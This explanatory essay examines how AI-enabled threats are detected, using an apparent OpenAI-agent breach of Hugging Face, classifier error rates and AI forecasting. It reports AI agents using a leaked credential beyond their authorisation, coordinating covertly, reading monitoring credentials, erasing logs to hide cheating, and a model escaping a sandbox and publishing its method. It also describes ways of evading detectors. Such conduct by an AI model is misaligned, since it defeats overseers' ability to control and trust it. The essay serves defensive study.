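OpenAI's tools and staff noticed something wrong three times before the break-in on 11 July, but people then had trouble deciding what the signals meant. In June, the responders found the message board that the agents were using to share information, although OpenAI had meant most of them to work alone. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

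A monitoring AI that could read the notes of both the May team and the July responders might have connected them, but only if the May team had written its observation down somewhere the AI could reach. Much of detection depends on this kind of record-keeping.

The alert of 19 July came six days after the agents' last recorded action against Hugging Face and concerned their later activity inside OpenAI's own network. OpenAI connected this activity to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Neither company could have confidently identified the attacker from its own records alone.

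Axios reports that by then the agents had also read 956 secrets stored at OpenAI, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. An intruder with those credentials may be able to interfere with the records that detection depends on.

OpenAI has since extended a different kind of monitoring, in which one AI reads the chain of thought and actions of another. It had mostly used this on agents that wrote code for its staff, and much less on research tests. The agents in the attack were often very open in their reasoning, whereas a network sensor would have recorded only their connections. One agent described its plan to use a leaked credential against Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and kept considering it.

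According to OpenAI, the system it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the system would catch the next attack, because OpenAI used hindsight from its investigation to make the monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. An earlier alert also might not have stopped the agents, since the staff who received the alert in June let the test continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, and this rule may matter as much as the new monitor.

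OpenAI also began to evaluate an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of judging each step separately. This is a way to connect weak signals within a single agent's work. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Stephen Casper of Harvard, who was surprised that OpenAI had not done this before and thought it should be standard.

### Watching how people use a model

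Hugging Face could watch its own servers, while a company that runs an AI model for customers can watch what people ask the model to do. It monitors their requests, the model's answers and the actions the model takes with tools. Small, fast models usually check these first and pass suspicious cases to a larger model or a person. The company may then block a request, close an account or warn a victim.

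Monitoring uncovered the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent about ten days working out its extent while closing accounts and notifying victims. The hackers had told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing, and had divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. By the time Anthropic stopped them, they had already broken into a few of their targets.

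As part of its investigation, OpenAI replayed recorded runs from the Hugging Face attack through "auto-review", a tool in which a second model checks risky actions before an agent carries them out. OpenAI reports that in these preliminary experiments the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. A reviewer that flagged every action would have done even better, so the result means little without a figure for how often the reviewer flags harmless actions.

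Scanning at scale can also reveal trends that no single case would show. OpenAI used AI monitors to review millions of past runs. In one training run behind the model that led the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, while the more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply. A simple count of incidents would have missed this rise, but the monitors could tell serious cases from trivial ones because they read the agents' messages to each other.

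Monitoring by a developer mainly misses models that the developer does not run. When Hugging Face first disclosed the attack, it could not tell whether the agents were using a commercial model or an open-weight one on private machines. If the model was open-weight and run privately, no developer would have had any requests to scan. Similarly, when Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, Z.ai could not see what its model was doing, and it would have seen no more if a criminal had been running it. OpenAI ran its agents itself, but they still slipped through because the company had not applied its customer safeguards to its own research tests.

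### Sequencing what is in the sewage

If someone used a privately run AI model to help make a dangerous virus, the first available evidence might be biological. With many viruses, infected people shed viral genetic material into the sewers, even if they feel well or never see a doctor. Laboratories can read the genetic material in a sample from a treatment plant and compare it with databases of known organisms. This produces a list of what is in the sewage, with an alert if something dangerous appears or starts to increase.

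Wastewater sequencing has given useful early warning of known viruses. In *Wastewater sequencing reveals early cryptic SARS-CoV-2 variant transmission*, Karthikeyan, Levy and colleagues (2022) tracked the coronavirus in San Diego. They detected new variants in wastewater up to 14 days before they appeared in sequenced patient samples, though the lead was not typically that long. They also found instances of spread that patient sampling had missed. However, the team was looking for variants of a known virus, and first copied the coronavirus's genetic material many times so that there was enough to read.

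A laboratory cannot run a targeted test for a virus nobody has heard of, so it has to read all the genetic material in the sample, which is much less sensitive. If one genetic fragment in ten million comes from the new virus, a laboratory that reads 100 million fragments will find about ten from the virus. If infections double every week and the sampling stays the same, it will find about 20 the next week and 40 the week after. This growth is suspicious even if the fragments match nothing in any database. But in the early weeks, when the virus is a hundred times rarer, the same laboratory will usually find nothing.

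Growth can also have harmless causes. One of the most common viruses in sewage infects pepper plants and reaches the sewage through people's food, so a change in diet can look a little like an outbreak. Ordinary software does most of the matching against databases. AI could be most useful for the fragments that this software can't match, by estimating whether they are likely to come from something that infects people.

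The main limitation of sewage monitoring is that it detects an infection only after people have caught it, so it can shorten an outbreak but cannot prevent the first cases. It also misses people whose homes are not connected to a sampled sewer, and viruses that leave little trace in human waste.

### Filtering the world's news

Sentinel, a small organisation that looks for early signs of global catastrophes, covers a much wider range of dangers with much less precise data. Its founders, Nuño Sempere and Rai Sur, combine AI filtering with human forecasters. In 2024 its tools processed about two million news items a week. Sur and Sempere (2025), in *Sentinel*, also list social media posts about AI incidents and new pathogens, and Chinese military news, among the organisation's sources. The forecasters study what the filter passes on, estimate how likely it is to lead to a catastrophe, and publish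 a brief every week.

Sentinel leaves the final judgement to people because its founders believe that some people are very good at predicting events a few months ahead. Their evidence is that Samotsvety, the team the core forecasters came from, won a forecasting competition with a score about twice as good as the runner-up's on one measure of accuracy. But this result doesn't show how many important stories the software discards before the forecasters see them.

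The filter could be discarding many relevant items. If five forecasters each read 400 items a week, they read 2,000 in total, or one in every thousand, and only software screens the rest. Forecasters eventually learn from events which of their predictions were wrong, but a wrongly discarded story goes unnoticed unless it later turns into a disaster. Sentinel could check for these mistakes with little effort by having people read a random sample of the rejected items.

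Sentinel is also meant to act on what it finds. It has recruited a reserve team with varied skills for emergencies, on the theory that a warning is more useful if people are ready to respond. As of November 2025, it had secured $700,000 of a planned $1.6 million budget and was seeking money for, among other things, an emergency alert system and a head of emergency response.

The main weakness of news filtering is that it misses anything unpublished. OpenAI's staff saw the message board in May, but the public first heard of the attack on 16 July and of OpenAI's part in it on 21 July. News filtering therefore could not have found the story in June, when stopping the tests would have prevented the break-in.

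### What all four can miss

Network monitoring, usage scanning, sewage sequencing and news filtering have different blind spots, so one may catch a threat that another misses. A virus designed on a private computer leaves no usage for an AI company to scan, but sewage sequencing may detect it. Network monitoring may still detect an attack that uses an open-weight model.

Some harm leaves no record for a monitoring AI to analyze. A group could design a pathogen with a private model, store it in a freezer and tell nobody. An intruder might also remove the record. OpenAI found that during tests its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that the evaluator would not notice they had cheated. It discovered this by reading their chain of thought, where the models described it openly. A model that did not write such plans down would be harder to catch. Better analysis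 cannot make up for a missing record, so the remedy is to collect more data or to keep copies where the monitored system cannot reach them.

Other harm does leave a record, but the record doesn't match anything the system has been told to look for. The responders could see OpenAI's message board on 27 June. They had procedures for security breaches, but agents leaving notes for one another did not obviously count as one. OpenAI has since acknowledged that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents.

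Tripwires offer a partial answer, and OpenAI is adding some. A company might, for example, leave a fake password where no honest user has reason to look. Anyone who tries the password sets off an alarm, even if they found it by a new method. The company can also tell a language model to report anything strange that could become dangerous, which covers more than any fixed rule can. A model with that instruction might well have reported the message board in May, but it would also report many strange but harmless things.

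## Why rare threats produce mostly false alarms

Even an accurate detector will raise many false alarms if nearly everything it examines is harmless. The proportion of its alarms that are real depends on the detection rate, the base rate and the *false positive rate*, which is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose a system examines N events and a share b of them, the base rate, are real threats. There are then b·N threats and (1 − b)·N harmless events. If the system flags a share d of the threats and a share f of the harmless events, it raises d·b·N true alarms and f·(1 − b)·N false ones. Its *precision*, the share of flagged cases that really are threats, is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms. N cancels out, which leaves:

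precision = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

A large network might record 10 million events a day, of which ten are real threats. If its detector catches 99% of threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events, it will raise an average of 9.9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones a day, so its precision will be about 0.1%. Elastic gave 30 minutes as the time a person needs to investigate each alarm without AI. At that rate, investigating every alarm would take more than 600 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

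A higher detection rate would hardly change this. Catching every threat would add one true alarm every ten days, whereas cutting the false positive rate to a tenth would raise precision to about 1%. Half the alarms would be real only if the false positive rate fell to about the base rate, which is one in a million here. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a milder example from content moderation. If 0.1% of items break a policy and a language model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false.

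*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this formula, a form of Bayes' theorem, to computer security. The base-rate fallacy is people's tendency to overlook the base rate when they judge a test. Axelsson imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, 100,000 events a day and two intrusions a day. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusion could raise no more than one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events. With one false alarm per 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that people would then stop paying attention to them.

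Axelsson took studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships to suggest that most people lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time, though nobody had yet run such experiments with intrusion alarms. He also found that, in published tests, the best detectors of known attack patterns came close to meeting his requirement. But the anomaly detectors tested, which flag unusual behaviour as Nouri's "defensive AI" would, had false positive rates at least ten times too high.

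The base rate also depends on what the system counts as a case. Suppose the network groups its 10 million events into 100,000 sessions, and each of the ten threats falls in a different session. At the same error rates, precision would rise to 9%. But a long session gives a detector more chances to make a mistake, so the false positive rate would probably rise too.

### Adding a second check

Security teams therefore rarely send every initial alarm to a person. Suppose a second check keeps 95% of the network's true alarms and only 1% of the false ones. About 9.4 true alarms and 100 false ones remain each day, precision rises to about 8.6%, and seven analysts can review them all. But the second check also discards a real threat about every two days.

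This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. Two detectors without access to the call-out log, for example, will probably both flag the engineer called out to a burst pipe. If the second check keeps 30% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 3,000 remain each day, precision is only about 0.3%, and the company needs nearly 190 analysts. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 1% false positive rate in both cases if it had tested the second check on ordinary events rather than on those the first check had wrongly flagged. AI models tend to share mistakes, so a second model may repeat the first one's false alarms.

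Anthropic has built a two-stage system to stop people from using its models to make weapons of mass destruction. The first stage is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The second is a separate language model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that during a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal, so fewer than one in 100 of the probe's alarms led to a refusal flag. Since nearly all the traffic was presumably harmless, this is close to the 1% in the example. The paper also reports that the probe's errors overlapped less with a language model's errors than two language models' errors did with each other, which is a good reason to build the two checks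 differently.

Another of Anthropic's systems shows the drawback of a second check more clearly. It reviews the actions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, before they take effect. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the first filter wrongly blocks 8.5% of harmless actions. A second check of the same record, with step-by-step reasoning, cuts this to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions that get through rises from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is a rough figure because it comes from only 52 real cases. Still, an increase is expected, because a second check that reviews only the first one's alarms can dismiss real threats but can't catch those the first one missed.

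### When to respond to a probable false alarm

An alarm that is probably false may still deserve a response. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, C the cost of a needless response, and L the loss that a needed response prevents. Responding wastes C if there is no threat, an expected cost of (1 − p)·C. Doing nothing loses L if there is one, an expected cost of p·L. Responding is therefore better when p·L is greater than (1 − p)·C, which rearranges to:

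respond if p > C / (C + L)

Suppose the loss is 1,000 times C, the cost of a needless response. The threshold is then 1/1,001, or just under 0.1%, and the share of real threats among the first detector's alarms falls just short of it. Responding to all those alarms would waste 10,000 C a day and prevent losses of 9,900 C. The good second check cuts the waste to 100 C and still prevents losses of about 9,400 C. The poor second check prevents the same losses and wastes 3,000 C. A company can therefore save money by responding to every alarm that passes the poor check, even though 99.7% of them are false, provided a needless response costs so little compared with the loss.

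At the water company, the monitoring AI put the chance of a break-in at one in five. By this rule, a response is justified if the loss it would prevent is more than four times the harm of acting needlessly. Suspending one contractor's account at night easily meets that standard. Disconnecting the station would do more harm, so it is justified only if it would prevent a larger loss. In Claude Code, a needless response does very little harm, since the agent usually finds another way to do the task.

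Developers also apply this reasoning when they decide how sensitive to make a detector. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) weights the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, this weighting still amounts to treating a missed attack as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

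The rule treats C as fixed, but the thousandth needless lockout in a week will do more damage than the first, because by then people will be looking for ways around the system. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring the signals makes the system useless. The rule also needs a base rate to calculate p, and nobody knows the base rate for a new kind of threat.

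L is the most troubling term when the feared loss is a catastrophe. If L is a billion times C, a chance of about one in a billion is enough to justify a response. A worldwide guardian that took every possible extinction seriously could justify almost any interference this way, so its estimates of L would need at least as much scrutiny as its detector.

### What published error rates imply

One of the most recent detectors of hacking misuse is a probe that Reflection AI trained on its model Beam. Alfano, Stein and colleagues tested it at a standard and a stricter setting in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026). They measured false positives on a difficult set of harmless sessions and on 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. The last two columns of the table below apply the precision formula to their results, using two assumed base rates.

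| Setting and type of harmless session | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision if 1 session in 100 is harmful | Precision if 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary coding | 94.1% | 0.56% | 63% | 1.7% |
| Standard, difficult | 94.1% | 5.44% | 15% | 0.2% |
| Strict, ordinary coding | 80.2% | 0.09% | 90% | 8.2% |
| Strict, difficult | 80.2% | 0.98% | 45% | 0.8% |

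If one session in 10,000 is harmful, even the best of these results would mean about 11 false alarms for every true one. That would be acceptable for a first stage that passes cases to another check, but a poor basis for closing accounts automatically. The 0.09% figure is based on about three wrongly flagged sessions, so the true rate could easily be twice as high. The stricter setting makes alarms on ordinary coding about five times as precise, but it misses a fifth of the harmful sessions.

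Test sets usually contain far more threats than real traffic does, which makes detectors look better than they are. *StepShield* (2026), a study of when to intervene against rogue agents, reports 60% precision for a detector with a detection rate of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 5.6%. That precision assumes that 8.1% of cases are real threats, a rate the paper calls realistic. If only one case in 10,000 were a real threat, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.2%.

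The problem is common in research on hijacked agents, which follow instructions that an attacker has planted in something they read, such as a web page. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents. In the test sets that mixed harmless cases with attacks or other anomalies, the attacks and anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total, and no evaluation varied that share. One detector built for the paper caught 77% of attacks and scored respectably on a standard measure of accuracy that ignores the base rate. It would raise 12 false alarms for every true one if 2% of sessions contained attacks, and only 0.4% of its alarms would be true if 0.1% of sessions did.

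The choice of harmless cases mattered nearly as much. At the 2% attack rate, the same detector's precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard cases. A buyer therefore needs to know which harmless activity a vendor tested on, and ideally should measure the false positive rate on its own network. This is fairly easy, because nearly everything there is harmless.

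### Attackers who adapt

The detection rate is much harder to measure, because it depends on what attackers will do next. A published rate is an average over the attacks that the testers chose. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks by any of 99 common methods, but only 10% of attacks by one obscure method. A test that covers all 100 methods equally will give a detection rate of about 98%. But an attacker who discovers the obscure method will use it every time, and the detector will catch only 10% of those attacks.

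Finding such a method can be easy. Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite plain hacking requests as stories, without learning from failed attempts. The share of attacks that their chosen probe missed rose from 8.6% to 42.5%. When they used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash as the detector, the share missed rose from 8.6% to 20.7%.

Abbasi and colleagues cut their detector's detection rate from 77% to 3% by adding 1,200 characters of padding to the replies that agents received from their tools. The detector had learned that hijacked agents in its training data tended to receive short replies, and an attacker who plants text in a reply can make it longer. They did not check whether the padded attacks would still have hijacked the agents, but the result shows how a detector can score well by relying on something the attacker controls.

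A fall in the detection rate is also hard to notice. If the first detector in the network example went from catching 99% of threats to catching 50%, it would raise about 10,005 alarms a day instead of 10,010. Missed threats would rise from one every ten days to five a day, but staff who looked only at the alarms would see nothing unusual. This is one reason to audit the cases a system dismisses.

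Attackers can exploit false alarms too. Axelsson repeats the old advice that burglars should break in during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. A network intruder could also set off false alarms on purpose until somebody made the detector less sensitive.

Testing against live opponents gives a better estimate, but many tests don't use them. Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks by an automated attacker against Beam and found that their probe would have cut the success rate from 8.3% to 0.6%. The attacker had never faced the probe, so it couldn't look for a way past it.

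Defenders can adapt as well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which the safety company Apollo Research attacked the Claude Code check and shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the check. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the stronger check caught about half of those it had previously missed. Over both sets, the share of missed attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

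Cunningham and colleagues report how much effort it took to attack the two-stage system against weapons misuse. Human testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to discover. These figures are a better guide to what a determined attacker could do than a detection rate on a fixed list of attacks, though a state-backed group could spend far longer than the testers did.

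## How well AI judges the seriousness of a threat

The rule for responding to an alarm depends on accurate estimates, such as the water company's one-in-five chance of a break-in. The login records don't give this figure directly, so a model or a person has to estimate it. A large enough error will lead to the wrong response even if the detector worked correctly.

### From evidence to an estimate

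An assessment should start with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "An AI agent will force at least one hospital in this region to cancel operations before the end of next year," rather than "AI threatens hospitals." The model then verifies the facts behind the claim, which includes checking whether several news stories all rely on the same press release.

Next, the model looks for comparable cases. If attackers forced a hospital in the region to cancel operations in two of the past ten years, 20% is a reasonable starting estimate, which the model can raise if hacking agents have become cheaper since. It estimates severity separately, because a cancelled clinic and a week without emergency care would both make the claim true. Finally, it lists what would change the estimate, such as a second hospital reporting the same intruder.

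Specialised AI forecasters already do much of what judging a threat requires. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked a system from FutureSearch how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It produced an estimate of 7%, citing 212 sources, in five minutes and for $8. Its reasons included 50 years of failed vaccine research and the likelihood that few people would take regular precautions against a mild illness. Its answer also included the caveat that the country doesn't count colds well enough to confirm a fall. A rival company's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10%.

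AI forecasters seem to do better when they look up comparable cases. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of research by the forecasting site Metaculus, describes a survey of 39 people who had entered bots in a tournament. About a third of the prizewinners had their bots look up similar questions that had already been settled, and none of the other respondents did. This is only a correlation, and skilled bot makers probably do several other things better too.

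### The Canary Protocol

Mike Brooks published the Canary Protocol, a prompt for rating threats in the news, in *What If We Used AI to Detect Threats to Humanity?* (*Psychology Today*, April 2026). He instructs the model to research the facts, to be as sceptical of dismissal as of alarm, and to say when it can't verify something.

The model then fills in a "Canary Card". It summarises the claim in one sentence, records how far the facts have been verified and picks one of four verdicts: genuine alarm, true but overstated, moral panic, or noise. It scores the evidence and the threat out of ten and chooses an alert level between "No Signal" and "Critical Warning". It then adds a short analysis, with an outlook for two, five and ten years, an indicator to track and a note on what would change the assessment.

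Brooks's prompt covers most of the steps above but does not require comparable cases or a probability. A threat score of eight could mean a likely moderate harm or an unlikely catastrophe, which may call for different responses. It is also hard to imagine an event that would show eight was right and six was wrong.

Brooks developed the prompt with five AI systems (Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek) and then ran a blind test on five claims. He reports that the systems' answers converged by 80% on average. All five classified climate change as a genuine alarm and the fear that video games cause violence as a moral panic. Both are easy cases, since the models' training data must contain a lot of writing about them.

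Brooks then tried a new case. Anthropic had just announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. A researcher had asked Mythos to escape from a sandbox. It did, and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Brooks pasted the same article about this into a new conversation with each of five systems. All of them scored both the evidence and the threat at seven or higher, with a median of nine for the evidence and eight for the threat. Three chose "genuine alarm" and two chose "true but overstated".

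The systems were largely following instructions when they all blamed structural causes instead of a political party and all recommended cooperation, the results that struck Brooks most. In his prompt, he told the model to "strip all tribal framing", to list "systemic drivers (not partisan blame)" and to suggest collective as well as individual actions.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Agreement between models about a threat is good evidence only if they make different mistakes. Suppose one alarming article in ten describes a serious threat, and each model judges alarming articles correctly 80% of the time. If one model says a threat is serious, the probability that it is right is 31%, up from 10% before the model's judgment. If five models say so and their mistakes are independent, the probability rises to 99%. But if all five make the same mistakes because they adopt the article's slant,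 it stays at 31%.

Brooks's five systems were probably closer to the second case. They read the same article, followed the same prompt and had learned from much of the same text, so they were likely to make *correlated errors*, mistakes that several systems tend to make on the same cases. If the article exaggerated what Mythos had done, all five could have done so too. They may still have been right. The attack on Hugging Face three months later suggests that concern about escaping models was reasonable, but one event can't show how often the protocol gets such judgements right.

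The forecasts about colds came from two companies and a person who presumably did their own research, so their agreement is somewhat better evidence. But nobody will know the outcome until 2040.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual way to measure accuracy is to collect many forecasts, wait for the outcomes and score them. The most common measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. If p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score for one question is:

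Brier score = (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that attackers will exploit a certain flaw within a month. If they do, it scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If they don't, it scores 0.8² = 0.64. A forecaster who says 50% every time always scores 0.25. Averaged over many questions, the score rewards honesty, because forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probability they believe.

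ForecastBench, the main public comparison of AI systems with superforecasters, uses a scale on which a perfect forecaster would get 100 and one who always says 50% would get 50 (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Superforecasters get 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models with no special tuning just over 61. All of these scores are closer to 50 than to 100. From Harford's description, 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097 and 62.8 to about 0.138.

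### AI against expert forecasters

AI systems have quickly caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and similar sites. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that superforecasters still led on these in spring 2026, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI (lower is better). By July, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked slightly above them on the same questions, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The benchmark's other questions come automatically from data series such as share prices and conflict records, and AI systems had matched the superforecasters on these in May.

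The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions. The institute adjusts for the questions' difficulty but concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that these forecasters worked largely alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute itself acknowledges that the human forecasts are old.

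Copying is a more serious problem for threat assessment, because a monitoring AI that meets a new threat will usually have no market price to start from. On market questions, forecasters can see the current price, which already sums up what other people believe. Good Judgment notes that one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human and AI, and found none that reliably beat the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

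Metaculus runs a fairer comparison, in which people and bots answer the same questions at the same time and the bots can't see the people's forecasts. In spring 2026, Metaculus gave 297 questions to 173 bots, most of them from outside developers, and gave 99 of those questions to ten professional forecasters, whom it calls "Pros". Some questions were yes-or-no, and others offered several choices or required a number, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Metaculus combined the ten best bots into one team and the Pros into another. A negative score in the table means the Pros did better.

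| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically significant win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result, which Wilson (2026) published on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, is far too close to show which team is better. Individual Pros still did well, and four of the ten beat every bot, though nine had done so in the spring. Combining more bots did not help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08 because the weaker bots lowered its score. Someone who runs the Canary Protocol on ten chatbots instead of two could have the same problem.

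These results are strong evidence that AI can forecast ordinary political and economic events over a few months about as well as the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, attributes this mainly to the AI's research. One agent, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and he says AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week.

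### Growth, surprises and "what if"

AI has a worse record at forecasting things that grow fast, which AI-enabled threats often involve. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave language models data from the rising part of simulated epidemics and had them forecast what came next as a range of values rather than a yes or no. In each simulation, a public health measure later brought the epidemic under control. Models that scored higher on general benchmarks tended to make worse forecasts, with a correlation of −0.62 across 27 models. When the growth was linear, more capable models did better, even if a crash followed.

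The stronger models recognised the exponential growth and extended it too far. The same thing happened with American measles records from 1928 to 1962. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead but worse 20 weeks ahead. Background knowledge didn't reliably help. One model, forecasting Brazilian inflation, wrote that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still followed the trend, giving a middle estimate about seven million times too high.

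The Brier score can hide such errors. Suppose an outbreak ends at 2,000 cases, and two models had both given a 95% chance that it would pass 1,000. Both score 0.0025. But if one model's range went up to 5,000 cases and the other's to five million, a health department planning hospital beds would have had very different advice. Merrill and colleagues therefore recommend also scoring the whole range.

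Forecasts of AI progress have tended to err in the opposite direction. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that early in the summer, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, and AI did so in September. One miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, but Alexander says these forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and Todd's scoring of human forecasts also points to underestimation. To correct both errors, a monitoring AI would have to know which trends are about to break, because simply trusting trends more, or less, would not fix both.

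Decisions about threats also depend on conditional forecasts, such as how likely the water is to be contaminated if the company disconnects the pumping station and how likely if it doesn't. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and a new test is under way.

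### Why good records say little about catastrophes

Suppose the true risk of some catastrophe is 1% in each case, and a forecaster says 0.1%. The error can matter a great deal. If the loss that a response would prevent is 300 times the cost of a needless one, responding is worthwhile above about 0.33%, so the correct estimate justifies a response and the wrong one doesn't. Yet the Brier score barely registers the difference. For a forecast p and a true probability q, the average score works out as:

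expected Brier score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part is the same for every forecaster. With q at 1%, an accurate forecaster can expect a score of 0.0099, and one who is wrong by a factor of ten can expect 0.009981. The gap is less than 1%, and in a normal tournament luck would affect scores far more than that.

A test designed to tell the two estimates apart does better but still needs a lot of cases. Each case in which the catastrophe happens favours the 1% estimate by ten to one (0.01 / 0.001). Each case in which it doesn't happen favours the 0.1% estimate very slightly, because 0.99 / 0.999 is just below one. To combine cases, one multiplies these ratios or, equivalently, adds their logarithms. If the true risk is 1%, the average gain per case is:

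0.01 · ln 10 + 0.99 · ln(0.99 / 0.999) ≈ 0.0141

For the outcomes to favour 1% over 0.1% by 20 to 1, the sum has to reach ln 20, or about 3.00. The number of cases needed, on average, is therefore:

ln 20 / (0.01 · ln 10 + 0.99 · ln(0.99 / 0.999)) ≈ 213

Even 213 cases can mislead by chance. If the true risk is 1%, there is a 12% chance that nothing happens in any of them, and the evidence then supports the wrong estimate by about seven to one. The comparison is also valid only if the cases are independent and the risk stays the same. If each case is a year, collecting them takes two centuries, while AI systems change within months.

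A good record on other questions shows that a forecaster reasons well in general, but it is only indirect evidence that the forecaster can judge threats with no comparable past cases. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* illustrates this problem with human forecasters. In 2022 the institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had been settled, and the two groups had done about equally well. That record gives little reason to prefer either group's forecasts where they disagree about the long-term risks.

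### AI estimates of the risks from AI

Researchers can work around the lack of cases by breaking a catastrophe into steps that are easier to estimate. For a cyberattack, these might be getting into the network, moving between machines and causing damage. At each step, they estimate *uplift*, which is how much AI raises the attacker's chance of success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) reports that building a single model of this kind can take human experts up to a month of part-time work, and few people know enough about both AI and the threat.

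*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) therefore used language models to produce thousands of estimates. Each simulated expert was a model given a written profile of a particular kind of cybersecurity specialist. The model worked through the relevant abilities, gave a first estimate, considered what its confidence interval would imply and settled on a final number. The researchers averaged the results. They also tried a second round after combining the simulated experts' estimates, but it did not significantly improve the estimates. One human expert then checked all the uplift values for implausible ones.

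A panel of profiles is probably not much better than one model asked several times. Two small, informal tests in the Metaculus review found little or no benefit from giving a forecasting bot several personalities.

The researchers tested whether their estimator could tell hard hacking tasks from easy ones, whether its uplift estimates rose when the AI could solve harder tasks, whether the estimates moved in the right direction when attackers' skill and the strength of defences changed, and whether the trends matched those of human experts. These tests can rule out a useless estimator, but one that passes them all could still give estimates that are ten times too high, because none of the tests uses the outcomes of real attacks.

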